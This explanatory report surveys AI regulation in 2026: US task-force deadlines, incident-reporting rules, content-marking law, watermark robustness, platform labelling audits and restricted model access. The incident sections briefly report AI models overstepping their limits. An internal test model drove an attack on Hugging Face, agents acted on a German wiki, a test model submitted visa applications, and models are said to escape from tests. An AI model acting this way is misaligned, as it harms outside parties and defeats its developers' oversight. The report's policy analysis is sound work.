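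The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. (The White House's statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the internal controls. It will have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

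A company could meet all of these deadlines before anyone from outside had examined a model. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditor may also arrive a month before the company has any standards to audit against. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

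Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has also asked the president's science advisers for a report that will cover "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

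The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the task force's leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Developers will probably take the warning seriously anyway, because the same administration forced Fable 5 off the market in June.

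### How soon must a developer report an incident?

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, and BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains the two shortest. The American laws use a single category, the "critical safety incident".

| Rule | What has happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
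|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
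| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

The table leaves out Illinois, whose framework and audit duties start only in 2028.

California's definition covers a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. It also covers catastrophic harm and some cases of deception by a model. New York's definition is much the same.

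Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer sells a model in Europe and the United States. Its engineers discover that the model, working as an agent, has broken into a French hospital's network. Six hours later the hospital's patient monitors fail, and four hours after that a patient is injured as a result. The engineers learn of each event as it happens.

| Hour | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
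| 0 | Engineers discover the break-in. The EU's five-day period begins. Neither state requires a report yet. |
| 6 | The monitors fail. Patients are in danger, but neither state requires a report. |
| 10 | A patient is injured. The incident now counts in both states. |
| 34 | If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must have told a suitable authority under California's law. |
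| 82 | New York's report is due. |
| 120 | The EU report on the break-in is due. |
| 370 | California's ordinary report is due, as is any EU report on serious harm to the patient's health. |

If the monitors' failure counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the EU deadline would move up to hour 54. A temporary failure probably would not count.

California's 24-hour emergency rule is meant for imminent risks, but it starts surprisingly late. The break-in becomes a critical safety incident only when the patient is injured at hour 10. Unless the model had also deceived its developer, the rule would not apply at hour 6, when a warning could still prevent the first injury. Most developers would presumably call the hospital anyway.

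The incidents of 2026 fit these categories poorly. Nobody is known to have been injured at Hugging Face, so California probably required no report unless the deception rule applied. On the German wiki, the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Next Web points out that such behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline even in the EU. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. The company filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software service RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

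Short reporting deadlines also help only after the developer has noticed an incident. Anthropic apparently found its April incident in a review that began in late July, so even with a five-day deadline it would have reported the incident more than three months after it happened.

### Do the laws cover a model that only its developer uses?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says a "highly capable, internal-only research model" was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. The model's internal-only status matters in Europe because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that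 escape from tests.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's incident-reporting rules, because they apply to providers of models already on the market and this was an internal test of an unreleased model. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, finds the same problem in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

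Others read the Act more broadly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, though future incidents may fall outside the rule. It also notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions.

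The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Recital 97 of the Act gives this reading some support, because it exempts purely internal use only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A research model that helps build the next commercial one might fail the first condition, and a model that copies private data might fail the second. But recitals only guide interpretation, and it is hard to argue that a model nobody outside OpenAI could use was on the European market.

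Küsters's reading therefore fits the wording better, while Uuk's fits the purpose of the law. OpenAI says the internal model "primarily" drove the attack, which suggests that other models took part. If one of them was already on sale in Europe, the duty to report could apply because of that model, whichever reading is right. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers a case-by-case approach too uncertain for companies. He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption proved as broad as critics fear.

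The American state laws are clearer about internal models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and large developers send the state risk summaries that deal specifically with internal use. Zhang adds that the Illinois act lists development among the activities it regulates. But most disclosure duties in these laws begin when a developer releases a model. The laws affect training only indirectly, through risk assessments and, in Illinois, the yearly audit.

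An attack like the one on Hugging Face can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. The harm was probably too small to report under California's law, which does cover the model, while the EU's rules cover that kind of harm but perhaps not that model. To close the gap, California would have to pass a new law lowering its threshold. The EU might not need new legislation. Küsters suggests that the Commission could explain in guidance or in the Code how developers should report incidents from pre-release tests. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

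## How must AI-generated content be marked, and do the marks last?

Marking rules are meant to help people who come across AI-generated content, such as a voter watching a fake speech. Controls on the model do little for them at that point. The EU, China, India, California and South Korea have all adopted marking rules, but they disagree about who should do the marking. The best marks survive everyday handling such as compression, but skilled people can still remove many of them. A fake can also influence viewers who know it is fake.

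### Four ways to mark content

A visible label is text, an icon, or a spoken notice in a recording. People can read or hear it without software, but anyone can crop or cut it out.

Signed metadata is information attached to a file and protected by a digital signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For an AI-made image, it works roughly like this:

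1. The generator computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. It writes a manifest, a record containing the hash and statements such as which tool made the image and when.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the company.
4. A viewer's software later computes the hash again and checks the signature with the company's public key. If both match, nobody has changed the image or the manifest since the company signed it.

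The manifest is attached to the picture but is not part of the image itself, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. This means a missing manifest doesn't prove anything about where the picture came from. A valid manifest shows who signed the file, but not that the scene it shows really happened.

A watermark is part of the content itself. To watermark an image, software slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can find. The pattern covers the whole picture, so part of it can survive cropping.

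A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

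The detector turns the count into a score:

z = (G − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, the score is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

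A text of 50 tokens with the same share of green ones would score only about 2.1. Rewriting the longer text by replacing half its tokens would leave about 115 green ones at best, which also gives a score of 2.1.

Lowering the threshold to catch such texts would produce many false accusations. A school system that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30 with a threshold of 4, but about 18,000 with a threshold of 2.1.

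With the fourth technique, the provider leaves the content unchanged and keeps either a log of what its system produced or a fingerprint, a compact description that still matches after small changes to the content. It can then check a suspicious file against these records. There is no mark to remove, but the provider has to store a lot of data, some of it private, and outsiders depend on the provider to run the search.

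### What does the EU require?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who supply AI systems, must put detectable, machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deep fakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

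The European Commission (2026) interprets "deep fake" broadly in its guidelines on Article 50. The term covers content showing people or events that could plausibly exist, even if they are not real and the maker does not intend to deceive anyone. It includes a realistic invented influencer testing a real product, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

Providers do not have to mark the results of ordinary editing, such as spelling corrections or minor cropping. The guidelines also exempt translations, but not summaries. The duty does not cover source code or very short outputs, such as single words.

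Deployers may label art and satire unobtrusively, so that the label does not spoil the work. They need not label text if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, so a quick grammar check is not enough. If an editor approves an article and then has an AI system rewrite it, the exemption no longer applies. Providers and deployers are also exempt where the law authorises a use to detect or prosecute crime.

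The exemption for private individuals is more troubling. A person who makes a deep fake for personal, non-professional reasons does not have to label it, even when posting it on social media. Other laws may still forbid the deep fake, and the tool that made it must still add a machine-readable mark. But viewers will see no label unless someone else adds one.

### How does the European marking code work?

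Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. For most images, audio and video, it requires at least two layers of marking: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The watermark is a backup in case the metadata is lost. Logs and fingerprints are optional, and a provider cannot rely on them alone.

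Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens need no watermark, because current methods are too unreliable at that length. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts the limit at about 150 words. Many fake product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

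Providers must test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing followed by scanning, and whether they resist deliberate removal or copying. The code sets no maximum error rate, whereas China's chatbot standard has published minimum passing scores. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each provider uses its own tests, so a regulator can review the results but will find it hard to compare one company's with another's.

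Providers must also offer a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run, but never regulators, journalists or researchers. Providers may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, because its results can mislead. Attackers can also use a public detector to check whether they have removed a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage limiting the number of requests, which would slow attackers down but not stop them.

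For now, someone checking a suspicious video that has no metadata may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. For example, they could build a shared detector or add a readable "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use.

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of whom signed the provider section, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI and the image company Midjourney are not on the list and have to show the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

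### Why does China rely more on platforms?

China's labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. A service that generates content must add metadata to its files, and must add a visible label to material that could confuse the public, such as realistic faces and voices. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets the format. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls it the country's first mandatory national standard on AI.

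Article 5 of the Measures makes metadata compulsory but only encourages watermarks, mostly because of cost. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports an official saying that the system reflects what most platforms can afford. The metadata records only the latest platform that distributed a file, because recording its full history would cost more.

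The Chinese rules make up for weaker marks by giving platforms and users more to do. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms must check the metadata of what users post. They then add one of three labels, which Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes:

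| What the platform finds | Label |
|---|---|
| Metadata showing that AI made the content | Confirmed |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | Possible |
| Neither, but a visible label or other evidence of AI | Suspected |

Under these categories, a platform treats a screen recording with no metadata and no user declaration only as "suspected" AI content, even if the recording still shows the generator's visible label.

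The official quoted by Geopolitechs said that platforms do not have to analyse every unmarked file for signs of AI. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reported that China's cybersecurity standards committee has published six practice guides, which include a framework for detection. But a user who removes both the label and the metadata, and does not declare the content as AI-generated, may well avoid detection.

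A service may also supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* notes. In that case, Article 9 of the Measures requires the user to accept responsibility for labelling and the service to record who received the content and keep those records for at least six months.

### India, California and South Korea

India amended its rules for internet intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social media companies with more than five million registered users must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules set no minimum size.

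California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers providers of generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and provide a free detector. A 2025 amendment moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. From 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users a file's provenance data, and from 2028 it requires camera makers to offer a way of marking genuine recordings. This is useful because it does not depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes.

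South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that its output is AI-generated, and to tell people clearly when realistic sound, images or video are artificial. The act places no duty on ordinary users who share the output.

| Law | Who marks or labels | Who detects or checks | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers mark; professional deployers label deep fakes and some text | Providers supply detectors | Ordinary editing; private individuals; text reviewed by an editor |
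| China's Measures | Generators label and add metadata; users declare | Platforms check metadata and add labels | Visible label on request, with records |
| India's 2026 rules | Services that create synthetic media; users of large platforms declare | Large platforms check declarations | Text; routine editing |
| California SB 942 | Large generators | Generators supply a detector; large platforms show provenance data from 2027 | Text; smaller generators |
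| South Korea AI Basic Act | Businesses that offer generative AI | No specific duty | Lighter notice for art; ordinary users |

### One video under two systems

Suppose a vitamin company uses AI to make a video of a realistic but invented doctor praising its pills, and posts it on a large video platform.

| Stage | EU, if everyone follows the code | China |
|---|---|---|
| The tool generates the video | It adds signed metadata and a watermark | It adds a visible label and metadata |
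| The company posts it | It labels the video at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals | It declares that AI made the video |
| The platform receives it | It has no marking duty under the AI Act | It checks the metadata and adds a "confirmed" label and its own metadata |
| A viewer watches | The viewer sees the company's label and can use a free detector | The viewer sees the tool's label and the platform's |

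Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, labels AI-generated content with a small, semi-transparent line in the lower left corner, according to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*.

Suppose a fan makes the video for fun, and someone else screen-records it, crops out any label and posts the copy. In Europe, neither has to label it because neither is acting professionally. The copy has lost the metadata, and although the watermark may survive, it helps only if somebody runs a detector. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of fakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. In China, the person who posts the copy has to declare that it is AI-generated, but the platform may not notice if they don't.

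The EU's code requires marks that are harder to lose than those required by China's Measures, but only the Measures require someone to look for them. A platform that automatically checked every upload for watermarks would catch many copies that now go undetected, and the European plan for compatible detectors would make these checks easier.

### How many generators mark their output?

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18% had adequate visible labels for deep fakes. The study took place more than a year before Article 50 applied, so the figures show what companies did without a legal duty. Marking has probably become more common since, because the largest providers have signed the European code. Small services built on someone else's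 model are harder to reach, although they can use that model's watermark if it has one.

### Do the marks survive?

Metadata rarely survives a screenshot, so whether marks last depends mainly on watermarks. Good watermarks hold up well under ordinary handling. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) cropped watermarked images to a tenth of their content and still identified their origin more than 90% of the time, while fewer than one in a million unmarked images triggered a false alarm. The researchers were testing their own method, but cropping this severe is a demanding test.

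AI editing is harder for watermarks to survive. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eleven watermarking methods against AI tools that change part of a picture, redraw it or turn it into a video, and most of the methods failed. This is worrying because people use such tools every day and may remove a mark without meaning to. In the EU, however, an editing tool that substantially changes a picture must add its own mark, so the new version should still be identifiable as AI-made.

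Deliberate removal works even better. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked several kinds of image watermark without access to the detector. Afterwards, the detector could find even the most resistant watermark in only 43% of the images. Shamshad and colleagues (2025) describe the method that won a watermark removal contest. It succeeded 95.7% of the time with almost no visible damage to the images. Contest entrants are more skilled than most people who post fakes, but one of them could build the method into an app that anyone could use.

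Paraphrasing weakens text watermarks but does not remove them at once. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase marked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark, with false alarms limited to 1 in 100,000, so it would work on an essay but not on a short post.

An attacker can also add a false mark. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) showed that, for some watermarks, an attacker needs only one marked image to forge the mark on another picture. A politician could use such a forgery to dismiss a genuine, embarrassing photograph as AI-made. The low false-alarm rates in ordinary tests do not account for forgery, because those tests do not include deliberate attempts to cause a false alarm.

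### What do labels do to viewers?

Labels make people more sceptical, but not always about the right things. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-made images. Every label tested reduced belief in the claim that came with the image, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI did little to change whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

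Labels seem to matter less when the content is an argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, although most participants believed them. This doesn't necessarily mean that labeling failed, because the AI label still told readers where the message came from, and a sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it.

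In three small experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants deepfake videos of people confessing to crimes or other wrongdoing. Many participants were influenced by the confession despite a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. If this holds outside the laboratory, a deepfake could harm its victim even when the label works as intended.

In user tests for the EU's icons, designs with a word such as "modified" were clearer and more noticeable than those without one, according to Bontcheva and colleagues. The code therefore offers separate icons for "generated" and "modified" content. The tests measured whether people understood the icons, but getting people to understand an icon is easier than changing what they believe.

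### Are the marks worth requiring?

Marking rules may not stop people who make harmful fakes, because they can use tools that do not mark content. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can switch off a watermark that the software adds after generation. The EU's rules cover open-source AI systems, but the European Commission exempts developers who release only a component, such as a model on its own, and encourages them to build in marking. A fraudster in a country without marking rules can ignore these requirements.

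Supporters of marking can reply that most people use popular tools with the default settings. Marks added by those tools would identify a large share of AI content, including fakes made as jokes that others later took seriously. This is a good reason to require marks, but not to expect them to stop organised fraud or foreign propaganda.

Partial marking may also make unmarked fakes more convincing, since viewers could conclude that anything without a label is real. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of a similar effect when they surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. When some images carried AI labels, participants found false claims more credible if they came with human-made photographs. Labels on AI images made false claims less credible, as intended, but also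 reduced the credibility of true claims.

Better labelling cannot fully solve this, because a real photograph with a false caption correctly carries no AI label. Public education could help if it taught people that the origin of an unlabelled file is unknown. China's "suspected" label addresses a different part of the problem. It warns viewers about some files that have lost their marks, but it risks casting doubt on genuine ones.

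Some critics worry more about anonymity, because a mark that identifies a tool, a time and an individual file could help a government trace a satirical video to its maker. The European Commission answers that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The code requires detectors to delete uploaded files immediately after checking them. California's law bars detectors from revealing personal provenance data.

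These are reasonable protections against misuse of the mark itself, but they help less if a provider keeps separate account records that a court or the police can demand. The worry is more serious in China, where the metadata identifies the service and includes a reference number for the content, and internet companies must verify their users' identities. Asking for a video without a visible label also creates a record that is kept for at least six months. The rule applies equally to fraudsters and to satirists, who might have good reasons to ask for an unlabeled video.

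## What do platforms, app stores and AI vendors require of their own accord?

A watermark or a line of metadata helps viewers only if a platform reads it and shows a label. European law leaves much of this to the platforms, which have written their own disclosure rules. App stores and AI vendors also set conditions for apps and models. These terms can matter more to a developer than most statutes, because they apply to users in nearly every country and a company can enforce them without going to court, by removing a video or an app or by cutting off a customer.

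### When must people disclose AI content?

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to tell viewers when they use AI to "meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". Examples include a fake tornado moving towards a real city, or a public figure confessing to a theft that never happened. Meta has a narrower rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok's rule, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, covers realistic depictions of people or scenes.

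| Platform | What triggers disclosure | What the rule leaves out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI music that is the main focus of a video | Beauty filters, fantasy scenes, a clone of the creator's own voice | For repeated failures: a label added by YouTube, removal, or suspension from the programme that pays creators |
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Photorealistic video or realistic audio, if someone made or altered it digitally | Images | "Penalties", which Meta does not specify |
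| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people, if AI generated them or someone edited them significantly | Unrealistic content | Removal, as for other breaches of its guidelines |

All three companies' rules also bind the private individuals whom the EU's AI Act exempts from labelling deepfakes.

Meta's exemption for images is odd, since a fake photograph can mislead people as easily as a fake video. Meta does label images when it detects a signal that AI made them. If the signal shows only that AI modified the image, Meta puts the information in a menu instead of on the post. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that X lets creators label AI content but does not require them to. X does ban some kinds of manipulated media.

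Creators have a reason not to disclose AI use. YouTube promises that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or earnings, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with labelled content. YouTube also reserves its penalties for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose, so a single omission probably carries little risk.

Platforms can make the opposite mistake and label a genuine video. YouTube notifies creators when it adds a label automatically, and they can usually correct it. They can't if YouTube applied the label after manual review, or because the file contains C2PA metadata or came from YouTube's own AI tools. A filmmaker whose software records a small AI retouch in C2PA metadata could therefore be unable to remove the label.

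### What do Apple and Google require of AI apps?

Apple reviews every app before it appears in the App Store, so its rules work like a private form of licensing. According to PPC Land, the rules have explicitly mentioned AI companies since 13 November 2025. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require an app to disclose when it will share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get the user's explicit permission first. A diary app that sends entries to an outside chatbot for a summary would have to ask the user before sending the first one.

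Apple enforces this rule. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer complains of repeated rejections under it. In the rejection notice, Apple says the app must state what data it will send, name the recipient and get permission. Apple can remove an app that shares data without consent and bar its developer from publishing any apps in the store. The rule also covers apps from alternative stores in the EU and Japan, because Apple checks those too.

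Apple has further rules for apps that offer chatbots that are not part of the app's own code. The developer must filter objectionable material, respond to reports, let the app block abusive users, and restrict younger users' access to anything above the app's age rating.

Google's main AI rule, on offensive content, requires developers to prevent their apps from generating material that Google Play restricts, such as content that helps people exploit children, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The rule applies to chatbot apps in which conversation is a central feature, and to apps that generate images or video. Google can remove an app that breaks its policies and close the developer's account.

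Neither store's AI rules are aimed at the dangers that worry governments most. An app built on a model that is very good at finding software flaws could satisfy both stores' rules, as long as the app protected personal data and handled offensive output properly.

### Do platforms label what people upload?

TikTok (2025) reported that it had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025, and C2PA later put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content. Neither figure measures how much AI content TikTok missed. Auditors can estimate this by uploading content they know is AI-generated and checking whether a label appears.

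Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large test of this kind in October 2025 and a second in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the latest on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking rules began to apply.

| Audit | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best performer |
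| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted to the same five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms, using 17 files from ten AI tools | 61% overall; 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

Instagram seems to have improved most. In March it labelled only 15 of 105 images that Indicator had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September it labelled all five files from the same companies. Such a big change is unlikely to be luck, even though five files is a tiny sample.

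The other results are less encouraging. Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test carried machine-readable signals for platforms to detect. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both of OpenAI's files, which carried it. YouTube also missed OpenAI's video, although in March it had correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The September video came from OpenAI's developer tool, which may explain the difference. YouTube's 63% is only five files out of eight, so one more success would have raised it to 75%.

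Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could and checked what was left of the original marks. Most of the metadata was gone, but signals that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors can read generally survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a machine-readable record of its own label. When someone saves a video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore have nothing left to read.

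Uploading test files does not show what happens to the fakes that people actually see, so the same researchers also collected 10,722 public posts in late August. Their search words included "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as words about AI. They examined 500 posts by hand. Among the 400 that came from searches on politically or socially risky subjects, they found 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of them (33%) carried a platform's label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

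The true labelling rate for risky deepfakes could be even lower, because the researchers counted a post as fake only when they saw clear signs, and the best fakes may have fooled them. But platforms sometimes remove deepfakes instead of labelling them, and a sample of posts that are still online misses those removals.

The labels are not always easy to see. In the full collection, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

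Instagram did worse in earlier samples. In 2025, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI images and videos in TikTok's top search results and 23% of those on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts. Creators had added most of the labels in these older studies, but by August 2026 the platforms themselves were applying about 60% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. This is an improvement because people who want to deceive viewers will not label their own posts.

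### Who gets to use the most powerful models?

AI vendors can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave the model to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

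Anthropic chose the members itself. Starting with these companies made sense because billions of people depend on their software. But Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic, and a smaller bank had no obvious way to find out why JPMorgan Chase qualified and it did not.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need the least restricted models can ask for an invitation. Participants still may not steal data, deploy malware or test other people's systems without permission. A person whom OpenAI can identify has more to lose by misusing the model, although OpenAI learns little about their intentions from an identity check. In 2025, OpenAI had already begun asking some business customers for government-issued identification before they could use certain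 advanced models.

Some bans depend on nationality or ownership, not conduct. Both companies publish lists of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported countries, wherever it operates. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese company therefore cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

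The launch announcements for Glasswing and Trusted Access described no appeal for organisations that the vendor turns down. OpenAI did offer a partial remedy by letting users restricted by mistake by its automated filters regain access if they verified their identity. Apple gives developers more recourse, since its reviewers identify the guideline an app has broken and the developer can appeal, although the appeal goes to Apple.

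### Do private rules work better than law?

Companies write rules faster than legislatures do. TikTok's guidelines already banned undisclosed realistic AI media in March 2023 (TikTok, *Integrity and Authenticity*, 2023). Google Play announced its first policy for generative AI that October (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report*, 2023), and YouTube announced its disclosure rule in November (Euronews, *YouTube creators will soon have to disclose use of generative AI*, 2023). The EU's equivalent duties did not apply until August 2026.

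Companies can also change course quickly. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its moderation decisions, recommended labelling misleading AI media instead of removing it. Meta began labelling a wider range of content that May, according to its *Labeling AI Content*. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model two months before the White House had any procedure for reviewing such models.

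But platforms have often failed to apply the rules they announced. Two and a half years after TikTok's 2023 guidelines, platforms still failed to label two thirds of the posts in Indicator's first test. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the results showed such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a little harsh, given how much labelling improved by September. However, the improvement came as legal duties approached and then took effect, so it is weak evidence that platforms would have improved without them.

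A vendor can restrict a model completely and immediately by withholding access, so the argument from speed is much stronger for Glasswing than for labels.

The due process argument is also strongest when platforms remove channels, because losing a channel is a much more serious grievance than getting an unwanted label. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026. Enforcement can also depend on which channels attract press attention. YouTube removed 13 channels in October 2025 and banned six more in February 2026, both times in response to reporting by Indicator. Similar channels that no journalist had written about may have stayed up.

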